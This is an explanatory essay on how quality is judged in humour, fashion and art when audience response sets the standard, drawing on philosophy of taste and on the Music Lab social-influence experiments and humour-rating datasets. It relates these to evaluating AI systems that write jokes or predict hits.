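# AI performance in humour, fashion and art, where people's responses set the standard

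## How people's responses can settle what counts as good

Jokes, clothes and works of art succeed largely through what people do with them, here called uptake. People laugh at a joke or sit through it, wear a coat or leave it on the rail, and buy, share, exhibit, imitate or ignore a picture. AI systems now write jokes, design clothes and make pictures, and they also predict which ones people will like, so researchers need a way to judge how well they do it. Proof checkers and test suites can assess work in mathematics and programming without relying on people's feelings, but there is no such checker for a punchline. The question of what could take its place is much older than AI. Philosophers were arguing over the standard of taste in the eighteenth century, and in the twentieth, philosophers of art and psychologists added accounts of how institutions decide which works count.

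In an old joke, a man complains to his doctor that everybody ignores him, and the doctor calls out "Next!" A comedian might tell it to three audiences. Eight-year-olds who have never heard it shriek with laughter. Their grandparents, who have known it since childhood, groan. Visitors from a country where doctors don't call patients in from a waiting room listen politely through an interpreter and don't realise the joke has ended. Was it funny? Perhaps it was, and the adults were badly placed to notice. Perhaps it was funny only for the children. Or perhaps there is no fact beyond how much people laughed. Each answer has serious theories behind it, and the answers have different implications for what an AI system that "writes funny jokes" would have achieved.

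### Would laugh, or did laugh

Philosophers call a quality response-dependent if a thing has it because suitable people would respond to it in a certain way in suitable conditions. Colour is the stock example. Crispin Wright worked out one of the two best-known versions of the idea, which he put in terms of judgements. In outline, a concept F is judgement-dependent when this holds:

x is F if and only if a normal subject, in normal conditions, would judge that x is F.

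The formula alone does little to show that a quality depends on people's responses, because a similar formula is true of square tiles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces the difficulty to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts, but disagree about which fact explains the other. Careful observers judge a tile square because it is square, whereas with a response-dependent quality, the judgement explains the fact.

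Wright therefore adds further requirements. Anyone who has the concept must be able to know the formula without investigating, and the normal conditions must be described specifically, since "whatever it takes to get the answer right" would make the formula true of anything. For colour, he can specify an attentive observer with ordinary eyesight and an object in full view in the light of a cloudy summer noon. The conditions for jokes are harder to list. The listener should know the language and what a waiting room is, and should probably not have heard the joke before. It is far from obvious whether the list should include other people laughing.

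Wright himself also saw a problem, which is that creating normal conditions for a judgement can change the thing being judged. Suppose a chameleon is sitting in the dark on a green cloth. Someone must turn on the light to judge its colour, but the light makes it change colour, so the verdict is wrong about the chameleon in the dark. Wright retreats to a weaker formula: *if* conditions are normal, then x is F just when a normal subject would judge it so. Hindriks (2006) points out in *Acceptance-dependence* that this formula no longer covers anything outside normal conditions. The problem arises more often with jokes than with tiles. An experimenter who seats attentive listeners in a quiet room and hands them rating forms may well ruin a joke that would have been funny in a pub.

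Hindriks mainly disagrees with philosophers who extended this kind of account to social concepts such as "popular". He argues that popularity depends on what people actually feel, not on what they would feel. On his analysis, a thing is popular in a given setting if and only if many people there like it. A comic novel that nobody but its late author has read can still be very good on a judgement-dependent view of quality, because of what normal readers would make of it. But it cannot be popular, and no critic could make it popular by announcing that it was.

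The two kinds of quality also differ in whether everyone can be wrong about them. A whole audience can be wrong about whether a joke is funny if the microphone was bad, but Hindriks argues that people cannot all be mistaken about something like what counts as money in their own society, as long as they are right about one another's attitudes. Social concepts are also tied to a place and a group in a way that Wright's are not. For example, a coin can be legal tender in one country but not in another.

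Hindriks reserves his term "acceptance-dependence" for statuses that exist because people accept them, as shells are money where people treat them as money. He suggests "sentiment-dependent" for "popular". For art and fashion, the most useful sense is wider, in which a quality is acceptance-dependent if a thing has it only when a group actually responds to it in a certain way. This includes both a song that is popular because people like it and a novel that is a prizewinner because a jury with recognised authority declared it one.

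### Whose response

A "normal subject" can set the standard for colours, because people with ordinary eyesight mostly agree about them, but seems the wrong standard for poems. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argues that the standard is the joint verdict of true judges, wherever they are found. He starts from the view that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who contemplates a thing, which seems to make all tastes equal. Yet he thinks it would be as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton as to claim that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. A true judge has strong sense and delicate sentiment, has practised on the art in question, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice.

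Some of these marks are harder to meet than they seem. Practice includes returning to the same work several times, because a first encounter involves what Hume calls a "flutter or hurry of thought". Freedom from prejudice means adopting the position of the audience that the work addresses. On that reading, the grandparents, however practised, have to hear the doctor joke as an eight-year-old would before their groan counts. Delicacy is the power to notice small ingredients in a mixture, and Hume illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One detects leather, the other iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom.

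Hume expects the judges to differ sometimes because of temperament or the customs of their age, and he calls these differences blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between them. Comedy suffers most from differences of custom, and Hume writes that it "is not easily transferred from one age or nation to another". His examples are plays by Terence and Machiavelli in which the lady on whom the plot turns never comes on stage.

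Critics have long called the theory circular because it defines good art as what true judges approve, and true judges as the people who approve good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, narrows the charge to delicacy before answering it. One can check whether a person has good sense or a grudge without mentioning art, and practice and comparison require only a large and varied supply of works, good and bad. Delicacy is harder to check because a delicate judge must not only detect an ingredient but also feel the pleasure or displeasure it is fitted to produce, and nobody can check that without already knowing what is fitted to please.

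Windsor answers that Hume has a second way of finding good works, the test of time. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased people in Paris and London two thousand years later, which anyone can observe without a list of true judges. People can draw rough rules from lasting works about what pleases and what displeases. A critic who detects small amounts of the qualities that those rules identify in large amounts has shown delicacy, much as the key proved the kinsmen right.

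This breaks the circle, but it relies heavily on the test of time. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, when, on the usual account, a critic brought him back. Windsor replies that lasting approval is what counts, whoever sets it off. The test of time can't help with this season's coats, though, which are too new. Windsor is less confident about Hume's appeals to universal sentiment, and would replace Hume's single universe of taste with several "worlds", each with its own shared sentiments and qualified judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, other readers find a regress where the older critics found a circle, because even after the five marks pick out the judges, someone still has to decide whether a given judge's sense is good enough.

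In *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, Kölbel (2020) argues that the standard varies from person to person. On his account, it is correct for a person to call a thing funny if and only if that person is disposed, in favourable conditions, to be amused by it. So the children are right to call the doctor joke funny, and the grandparents may now be right to deny it, though they were right to call it funny sixty years ago. The visitors' case is less clear, because they may be wrong about their own sense of humour if favourable conditions include knowing about waiting rooms.

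Kölbel has a good argument against letting an ideal judge settle what counts as good. If a joke would amuse a listener, they have a reason to want to hear it, but the fact that it would amuse an ideal judge gives them no such reason unless they happen to be like the judge or want to become more so. This makes it puzzling that anyone should defer to experts, so Kölbel distinguishes three kinds of expertise. A person may be reliable about their own responses, good at detecting the features that cause responses, such as a grape variety or a painter's technique, or have a taste that others admire and want to copy. He suggests that wine experts owe their standing mostly to detection, though they may also know what other people's palates are like, and that art critics owe theirs partly to admired taste. The point about palates applies directly to machines, because knowing what other people enjoy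 does not require enjoying anything.

### The people who decide

Hume and Kölbel both treat judgement as something that goes on between a person and a work, but much of what happens to a work depends on organisations and reputations. In *The Artworld* (1964), Danto asked why Andy Warhol's plywood copies of Brillo soap-pad cartons were art when the cartons in a supermarket stockroom were not. He argued that the difference lies in a theory of art and a knowledge of art's history, which together make up an "artworld", rather than in anything visible. Fifty years earlier, without that theory and history, the boxes could not have been art. In the 1970s George Dickie made the social side explicit by defining an artwork as, roughly, an artefact that someone acting on behalf of the artworld has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. Philosophers call this family of views the institutional theory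 of art.

An object can count as art without being good, however. Danto says in passing that the Brillo box "may not be good, much less great art"; he is impressed that it is art at all. The theory explains how an object becomes open to praise and blame as art, but doesn't settle which it deserves. An AI-made picture can count as art because it hangs in a museum and still bore everyone who sees it.

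Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a psychologist who had followed a group of young Chicago artists over many years, went further and made value itself depend on gatekeepers. *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture* (Csikszentmihalyi, 1997) defines creativity as an idea or action that changes how people see, think or act. It needs a person who produces something new, a domain (the rules, symbols and existing works of, say, painting or chemistry), and a field (the editors, critics, juries, buyers and peers who decide whether the new thing enters the domain). A handful of leading professors was enough to certify Einstein's work. For modern art in the United States, he repeats an estimate that the field consists of 10,000 people in Manhattan. Few artists are selected. Over half a million Americans gave their occupation as artist in a census, but respondents to a national survey could name fewer than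 two living artists on average, and most of them named Picasso, who had been dead for decades.

Csikszentmihalyi holds that we cannot separate a person's contribution from society's reaction to it, even in principle. In his view, Van Gogh's paintings became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors judged them by new criteria. He thinks the question of whether Van Gogh would have been creative without this recognition is too metaphysical for science.

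His own evidence makes that hard to accept. The women in the art schools he studied showed at least as much creative potential as the men, yet twenty years later several of the men had won outstanding recognition and none of the women had. He concludes that external factors held the women back. That conclusion requires some measure of promise besides the field's decisions, because otherwise there would be no promise for those factors to hold back. The field is an excellent guide to which works are accepted, but it can miss good ones, and anyone who says it has needs a standard of the kind Hume sought.

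### Is there really no right answer?

Acceptance-dependent qualities have a ground truth, meaning a right answer against which to mark an attempt, although people often say that creative tasks have none. Someone can count how many people laughed or how many bought the coat. There are also facts about response-dependent qualities, but they are harder to establish because an investigator has to find out what suitable people would do in suitable conditions. The university lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004) give "humorous" and "fashionable" as examples of concepts that apply to some things and not to others, even though our responses decide which. Hume counts whether a critic has good sense or is free from prejudice among "questions of fact, not of sentiment". There does seem to be no fact about quality that would hold whatever anybody felt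 and, wherever differences are blameless, no single answer for everyone.

Realists about beauty or humour hold that the quality is in the work and good judges detect it, so people's responses don't settle what counts as good. Ordinary talk gives this view some support. The judgement that rotten eggs are delicious seems mistaken no matter who makes it, and Kant observed that a person who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree. Kölbel replies that when a verdict seems absurd, we are condemning the taste behind it, and that a creature that relished rotten eggs would be correct to call them delicious. He also says that people expect agreement from those whose taste they think they share, and that anyone who asserts anything is asking listeners to accept it for the sake of the conversation. Kant thought the demand applied to everyone without exception, but Kölbel denies that an informed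 person could reasonably demand that.

Mark Johnston's argument against Wright, set out in the lecture notes, gives the realist something stronger. Applied to the joke, it starts from the sentence "the children found it funny because it was funny", which sounds like an explanation. Replacing "it was funny" with the theory's equivalent gives "the children found it funny because children like them would find it funny", which explains almost nothing. On this argument, being funny must therefore be more than a tendency to amuse. According to the notes, though, the argument has little force for a word like "nauseating", since "it made him sick because it was nauseating" was never much of an explanation, and "funny" may well be more like "nauseating" than "red".

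Features of the joke do explain why the children laughed. The doctor's one word is an ordinary thing to say in a waiting room, it also proves the patient's complaint, and it comes last. A response theorist can accept all of this, as Hume does when he allows that objects have qualities "fitted by nature" to produce the feelings in question. The realist still needs a reason to call those features funny in a world where they amused nobody, and it is hard to see what that reason would be.

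Even a wholly social standard has some limits that nobody controls, and one is intelligibility. Danto imagines two identical frescoes, each a black line across a white ground, which their painters call *Newton's First Law* and *Newton's Third Law*. The line is the path of a particle in the first and the edge where two masses meet in the second, and a viewer could also see the sea under a clear sky. But Danto thinks nobody could sensibly see the line as *Love's Labour's Lost*. Novelty has a similar limit, since on Csikszentmihalyi's account a thing can be new only if it departs from the rules of an existing domain.

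Craft is another limit. Windsor points to the receding hand of a disciple in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, which is too large for its place in the picture. Anyone can check the proportions, just as anyone can check whether an arm will go through a sleeve. But the hand is a fault because this is an Italian baroque painting, and it might not be one in a cubist painting. Hume says of Ariosto's rambling plots that if people turned out to enjoy them for their incoherence, the incoherence would be no fault and the critics would have to give up their rule against it. So these limits rule out much of the worst work but do little to settle which work is best. The Music Lab, an artificial online market for unknown songs, gives some experimental support for a limit of this kind, since the best songs there rarely failed.

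### Four things "performing well" can mean

If there are several kinds of fact about quality, an AI system could perform well at comedy or fashion in one sense but not in another.

At its most modest, the claim that an AI system is good at humour or fashion could mean that the system can predict which jokes people will laugh at and which coats they will buy, much as a wine expert can know what other people will like. Two common kinds of software make such predictions. A recommender system chooses which items from a large stock, such as songs, videos or clothes, to show each user. It usually does so by estimating how likely the user is to click, play or buy, based on what that user and similar users did before. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, often people's choices between two answers or two pictures, until it can score new ones. They then use its scores to train another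 model to produce outputs that score well. Both kinds of software calculate predicted approval, an estimate of how much people will like something, and that estimate can be wrong.

Winning uptake is different from predicting it. A comedian can get a laugh without being able to predict which line will get it, and a forecaster with an excellent record may be unable to write a line. Winning uptake is acceptance-dependent, so it requires an actual audience. It is also weak evidence of why the audience responded well. Hume knew that authority or prejudice could give a bad poet "a temporary vogue", and a shop can make a coat popular by displaying it in the window.

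A work may also deserve uptake by the standard of a qualified judge. This doesn't depend on how many readers it has, so the comic novel in the drawer could meet the standard and the poet in vogue could fall short of it. Anyone who claims that an AI system's work meets such a standard has to say who the qualified judges are. On Hume's account, they share a standard, apart from blameless differences. On Windsor's amended version, they belong to one of several worlds of taste. Kölbel would say that each listener's own dispositions decide, so "deserves" has to mean "deserves it from this person" or express admiration for somebody's taste. The choice matters in practice because experts and lay readers often disagree about the same piece of writing.

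Finally, a maker can change the standard. Danto illustrates this by classifying every painting according to a set of yes-or-no features. Two features, representational and expressionist, give four possible styles: Fauvism has both, Ingres has only the first, Abstract Expressionism has only the second, and hard-edge abstraction has neither. With n features there are 2ⁿ styles. Danto suggests that a breakthrough adds a feature nobody had thought relevant, which doubles the number of styles. It also changes how existing paintings are described, because each one now either has the new feature or conspicuously lacks it.

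Innovation in this sense is at odds with prediction. A reward model trained on the preferences of art buyers in 1890 would have given Van Gogh low scores, and those scores would have accurately predicted what the buyers would pay for. It would also have given low scores to many pictures that were merely odd. Csikszentmihalyi thinks that only a later change in the field's criteria could separate Van Gogh's pictures from those. Someone who disagrees with him and believes that Van Gogh's pictures were good all along still couldn't have learned that from the scores.

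## Why popularity and quality come apart in cultural markets

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. MCA Records put $2.2 million into the first album of a singer named Carly Hennessy, but it sold only 378 copies in its first three months. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) use such cases to ask why professionals usually can't spot hits in advance, even though hits outsell everything else by so much that they seem different in kind.

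Sales figures can't show whether Harry Potter could have flopped, because they record only one history. So they can't disprove a fan's explanation that the book was what readers wanted and eight publishers missed it. Testing that explanation would mean rerunning events from the day of publication, preferably many times. Nobody can do that with a novel, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something like it with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

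### Forty-eight songs and eight histories

Their website, the Music Lab, offered free downloads of 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers. The songs had to be unfamiliar so that the bands' reputations would not influence participants. The researchers drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of a music-hosting site and dropped any that had toured widely or attracted much traffic. They used 48 of the 51 bands that agreed to take part, because no more would fit legibly on a screen. A college-radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of them. The researchers also asked participants about the three unused bands and an invented one called Peter on Fire, and two of the three were no better known than the invented band.

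Each participant saw a menu of band names and song titles. Participants who clicked on a title heard the song, rated it from one star ("I hate it") to five, and then chose whether to download it. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names, in random order. It divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero and people in one world never saw the counts in another, so the experiment ran the same market eight separate times.

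The researchers ran the experiment twice, with new participants and a different layout each time. In autumn 2004, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in an order that varied at random from person to person. In the influence worlds, each song's download count appeared beside it but did not affect its position. That winter, the influence worlds instead listed the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. This made popularity much harder to ignore. With the grid, participants had about a 20% chance of listening to whichever song was currently the most popular, and about a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

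### Measuring inequality and luck

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share m, which is its downloads divided by all the downloads in its world. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which economists also apply to incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S²m̄)

Here S is the number of songs, m̄ is the average share, and the double sum adds up the gaps in share between each song and every other. G is 0 when all songs have equal shares and comes close to 1 when one song out of many has a 100% share. For three songs with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The double sum counts each gap twice, so it equals 1.2. Dividing by 2 × 9 × ⅓ = 6 gives G = 0.2.

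When people chose independently, the Gini coefficient (G) was 0.24 with the grid and 0.19 with the single column. In the influence worlds, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 with the ranked list, so every ranked-list world was more unequal than any grid world. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the layouts to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

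An unequal market can still be predictable if the same songs win every time. The researchers therefore also measured how much a song's fortunes varied between worlds. Its unpredictability u is the average gap between its market shares in two worlds:

u = Σ |mⱼ − mₖ| / [W(W − 1)/2]

W is the number of worlds, and the sum counts each pair of worlds j and k once. Suppose a song wins 6% of the downloads in one world, 2% in another and 1% in a third. The gaps are 4, 5 and 1 percentage points, which average 3.3. That is large for a market of 48 songs, where the average share is about 2.1%. A song with 2% in every world would score zero. Averaging u over all the songs gives U, the unpredictability of the market.

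Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even if nobody influenced anyone. To allow for this, the researchers made the independent group twice as large as each world, split it into random halves 1,000 times, and calculated U for every split. With both layouts, the influence worlds differed from one another more than the halves did (p < 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in a hundred). U was also about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid. The original article presents this difference as established, but Salganik and Watts later reported a p-value of about 0.06 for it, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

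Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent. The worlds contained the same songs and interchangeable groups of people, so a forecaster could not have worked out which song would take off in which world, however closely they studied the songs or the people. People's preferences still affected the results. The songs that did best in the independent condition rarely did badly in the worlds, and the ones that did worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The market share of the best songs was the hardest to predict.

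Following the crowd can be sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of choosing a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city. But Salganik and Watts point out that while download counts are useful to each person who consults them, the more people rely on them, the less the final counts reflect what people would have liked on their own.

### Quality according to whom?

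The 2006 article defines a song's "quality" as its market share in the independent condition. This is a reasonable measure of unaided judgement, since that condition removes social influence and leaves everything else unchanged. But it is very different from the verdict of Hume's practised critics, because the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Participants also had to choose what to play from the names alone, so a song called "Trapped in an Orange Peel" may have drawn clicks that one called "Fear" did not. In 2009 Salganik and Watts replaced "quality" with "appeal" and noted that the two are not necessarily the same.

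The researchers also had evidence that their measure of a song's quality applied only to one population at one time. In March and April 2005 they had repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated earlier study. These recruits were older than the Bolt users, more often male and less often American. They played about twice as many songs and liked them less, giving them 2.6 stars on average compared with the Bolt users' 3.3. Their independent choices correlated only weakly with those of the Bolt users (r = 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement). "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the Bolt users' eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the email recruits' two influence worlds.

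Social influence again made success more unequal and less predictable in the new group than among people choosing independently. Success seemed more predictable than among the Bolt users, perhaps because people who play more songs are less likely to miss the good ones, though this rests on a comparison of only two worlds.

Comparing the experiments helps to separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the layout. The grid and the ranked list had similar audiences, and the songs' average rankings in the influence worlds hardly changed between them (r = 0.93), while inequality (G) rose from about 0.34 to about 0.50. The email recruits used the same ranked list as the second group of Bolt users. Inequality was about the same in these two groups, but the average rankings differed considerably (r = 0.52). The audience seems largely to determine which songs tend to be most popular, and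 the design of the market how unequal their popularity is. However, these rankings are averages over several worlds, and the ranking in a real market, which is a single world, could differ from the average.

### Turning the chart upside down

If people follow download counts, a song falsely shown as popular might become popular. Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They showed participants in two worlds the true counts for a while, then inverted the chart. The most downloaded song swapped its count and position with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later participants saw the false counts plus any real downloads made after the swap.

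The false ranking gave weaker songs more downloads than their appeal warranted and lowered the correlation between appeal and popularity. The best song nevertheless recovered, although it started at the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found that, among the later half of participants, it beat the worst song, with which it had swapped places, by 99 downloads to 58 in one world but by only 75 to 74 in the other.

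People also downloaded fewer songs in total, probably because the inverted list put songs they didn't want to keep at the top. A shop that inverted its bestseller list would sell more of its less popular products but fewer products overall.

### Do good works recover?

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor looked for the same kind of effect on a working news site, where users vote one another's comments up or down. Aral explains in MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* that a comment may have a high score because it is good or because a few early votes snowballed. Over five months the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, so that readers saw comparable comments with different scores. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, an unearned positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised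 the final rating by 25% on average. Unearned negative votes had no lasting effect, because users voted to correct them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on its initial one.

Van de Rijt argues that, given time, crowds usually undo accidents of this kind. Suppose people are choosing between A and B, and only 15% would choose A if they couldn't see what others had chosen. By chance, the first people to arrive include so many fans of A that 95% of the group choose it. If the next group give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them will choose A, so its overall share begins to fall. Once the second group is as large as the first, A's overall share is 75%, and the next people choose it only 45% of the time. The share keeps falling towards 15%, the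 only level at which new arrivals would choose A at the same rate as the people before them.

For A to stay ahead permanently, people must at some point choose it at least as often as the running count shows others to have done:

P(next person chooses A) ≥ share of past choices that went to A

A majority therefore has to produce an equal or larger majority. Van de Rijt found no sign of this in several well-known conformity experiments. In one, people tasted wines after seeing four fake ratings that put a vinegar-tainted wine above an untainted one, and about 17% agreed with the ratings.

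Van de Rijt also looked for self-correction in the Music Lab data, which are public (Salganik, *musiclab*). Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the ranking from the independent condition. The later half correlated more strongly with that ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the grid, a neutral layout, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected from a same-sized sample of independent downloads. With the ranked list, which put popular songs first, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75. Correction was therefore almost complete with the grid but not with the ranked list. Van de Rijt suggests that early participants missed many of the best songs because they had 48 to choose from and nothing to guide them.

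None of these experiments had run long enough for their results to settle, so van de Rijt ran another with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between pairs of options, including wallpapers, pieces of music and works of modern art. At the start, false counts showed the less-liked option with about 93% of the votes. About half of the first hundred people chose it, but the better-liked option eventually took the lead in all seven pairs. Another group saw only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen, so they had no choice if both had chosen the same one. In this group, the less-liked option won permanently in two of the seven pairs, one of election candidates and one of environmental measures.

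These findings conflict less with the Music Lab's than they seem to. U measures any difference in a song's market share between worlds, whereas van de Rijt asks whether the songs end up in the right order. A song could deservedly come first in two worlds with 8% of the downloads in one and 25% in the other, and van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerates differences in this way. The order may be enough for a critic, but a band paid per download cares about the share. A crowd also needs time to correct a score, and a comment on a news site may not stay in view long enough.

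Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because of marketing, product placement and media attention. Van de Rijt would classify much of this as restricted exposure, the condition under which bad choices lasted, since people can't choose a good song they never come across. Recommender systems can restrict exposure in the same way.

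### How the ranking rule changes the outcome

In the ranked list, popularity helped a song twice, through the number beside it and through its place on the screen. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, simulated what would happen under other rules, using a model that another team had based on the Music Lab data. The preprint, *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*, gives the chance that the next visitor listens to song i as

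pᵢ = vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

where vᵢ is the visibility of the song's position, Aᵢ is the attraction of its name and title, Dᵢ is its downloads so far, and α sets how much names count relative to downloads. After listening, the visitor downloads the song with a fixed probability qᵢ. Abeliuk and colleagues call this probability the song's quality, so the word means something different here from what it meant in 2006. In the model, other people's choices affect what visitors listen to but not whether they like it.

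Suppose two songs have αA = 10 and equally visible positions. If one happens to get the first five downloads, its chance of being played next rises from 50% to 15/25, or 60%. If those downloads also move it to a position with twice the visibility, its chance rises to 30/40, or 75%.

Abeliuk and colleagues ran 400 simulated histories with 50 songs each. When the list ranked songs by downloads, the best song sometimes ended up with very few downloads. They then tried a rule that continually estimates each song's quality and orders the list to maximise expected downloads. When the appeal of a song's name was unrelated to its quality, this rule picked out the best song and made outcomes almost entirely predictable. When the best songs had the least appealing names, the rule could no longer single out the best one, though it still favoured good songs.

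Making a market more predictable can also make it less equal. The rule for maximising downloads produced greater inequality than ranking by downloads did, and when it succeeded, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as the others. *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* proves that under a simpler rule, ranking products by quality alone, the best product almost surely ends up with a monopoly. That outcome is easy to predict, but listeners who prefer something else might not like it.

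In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) tested ranking by quality with 1,621 people. Each person chose one of ten science stories to read and could then recommend it. The researchers compared four rules for presenting the stories, using four separate groups of about 100 people for each rule. When participants could see how popular the stories were, outcomes varied less between groups if stories were ranked by the proportion of readers who recommended them rather than by total recommendations (p < 0.01). They conclude that markets become unpredictable because of how social influence is used, not because of social influence itself.

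This probably goes too far. The quality estimates used data pooled from all 16 worlds, so every quality-ranked world showed the stories in the same order at any given moment. That would have made the worlds more alike however good or bad the rule was, and a real shop has no parallel worlds to learn from. In the Music Lab's grid, popularity had no effect on a song's position, yet showing download counts still made success less predictable. A better ranking rule can reduce the role of luck considerably, but there is no good evidence that it can eliminate it.

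### What one history can tell a predictor

An AI system trained to predict hits from sales, plays or likes is trained on a single history, in which the luck of early choices is mixed with what people wanted. Salganik and Watts roughly estimate how much knowing people's tastes could help a predictor. They imagine an executive who must forecast the market shares of all 48 songs in one of the Bolt users' ranked-list worlds. With no information, the executive guesses 1/48 for every song, and the errors add up to 0.77 out of a possible 2. Knowing how the independent Bolt users chose can reduce this total by 16%, to 0.65.

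Success with a different audience was even less useful for forecasting. The results of the email recruits' influence worlds reduced the error in forecasting the Bolt users' influence worlds by only 2%. When the forecast was for the recruits' influence worlds, the recruits' own independent choices reduced the error by 38%, but the Bolt users' hits made the forecast 3% worse than blind guessing. An audience's independent choices were therefore a better guide to its hits than another audience's hits were.

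Salganik and Watts regard these figures as only suggestive, and the 84% of the error that remained was not all luck. Shares are much more equal in the independent condition than in the influence worlds, so a forecaster who understood social influence would raise the favourites' predicted shares and do somewhat better. But even a forecaster who knew all three results for the song that won 6%, 2% and 1%, but not which world was coming, would do best to predict 2%, and would be wrong by 1.7 points on average. More training data or a larger model can't reduce that error if the forecast is made before the release. Waiting until the first few hundred people have chosen can reduce it, because their choices already reflect some of the luck.

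The same limit applies when judging an AI system by its successes. If a song it wrote becomes a hit, the song is probably not among the worst, and if it flops, it is probably not among the best. The Music Lab results don't justify a much stronger conclusion from one release. To learn more, an investigator would need the intended audience to judge the song without knowing what others chose, or would need to compare its popularity across several groups of listeners who can't influence one another, which an experimenter can set up but a record company can't.

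## How votes, contests and expert panels measure quality

Even when listeners judge a song without seeing what others chose, researchers have to turn those judgements into a measure of quality. They usually ask people for star ratings, ask which of two works people prefer, convene a panel of experts, or count prizes and sales. A joke that does well by one method can do badly by another, because each method leaves out different information about what people think.

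### Star ratings

In *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017), Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues asked about 1,300 volunteers whether tweets were meant to be humorous. Anyone who said yes then rated the tweet from one ("Not Funny") to five ("Excellent"), and the researchers averaged the ratings.

An average rating of three out of five can mean that everyone was mildly amused, or that half the raters gave the joke five and half gave it one. A comedian who performs only for ticket buyers would much prefer the second joke. Some raters are also harsher than others. In the Music Lab, people recruited by email rated songs more harshly than Bolt users did, so a three-star song was above average for the email recruits and below average for the Bolt users.

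Averaging ratings hides how much people disagree, so in *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had competition entrants predict both how funny people would find a text and whether the ratings would vary by more than a set amount. The competition used 10,000 short texts, each rated by 20 people.

### The New Yorker caption contest

The largest collection of humour ratings comes from *The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest. The magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. The editors remove captions that are offensive, contain personal information or aren't humorous. Visitors to a website then rate the rest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3), and the editors use the ratings to make the final choice. In *Humor in AI* (2024), Zhang, Jain and colleagues published about 284 million ratings of more than 2.2 million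 captions from 365 contests. The average rating was 1.21. Even the top ten captions in each contest averaged only 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny".

If the website showed captions at random, visitors would spend most of their time on bad ones and might leave. It uses adaptive sampling instead, which means that the ratings so far determine which caption comes next. In the basic version, the website shows the caption x with the highest value of

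μₓ + √(2 ln(4Nₓ²) / Nₓ)

where μₓ is the caption's average rating so far and Nₓ is how many ratings it has. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as ratings come in. Suppose one caption averages 1.6 after 800 ratings and another averages 1.2 after 25. The first gets 1.6 + 0.19 = 1.79 and the second gets 1.2 + 0.79 = 1.99, so the website shows the second, which might still turn out to be good. If it still averages 1.2 after 100 ratings, its value is down to 1.66 and the website goes back to the first.

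Showing captions more often when they rate well is an efficient way to find the best caption but a poor way to measure the ordinary ones. The top 5% of captions received 821 ratings on average, and the bottom half about 85. Other things being equal, the average score of a caption with 85 ratings is about three times as uncertain as that of a caption with 821. A good caption that gets low early ratings by chance will appear less often, so it may be slow to recover.

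A crowd vote doesn't settle which joke is best either. The crowd and the editors seem to have preferred different jokes for a cartoon of aliens lost in a shopping mall. Zhang and colleagues list "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" as the human winner, but report that the editors picked "Oh sure, now you look at a map."

### Choosing between two works

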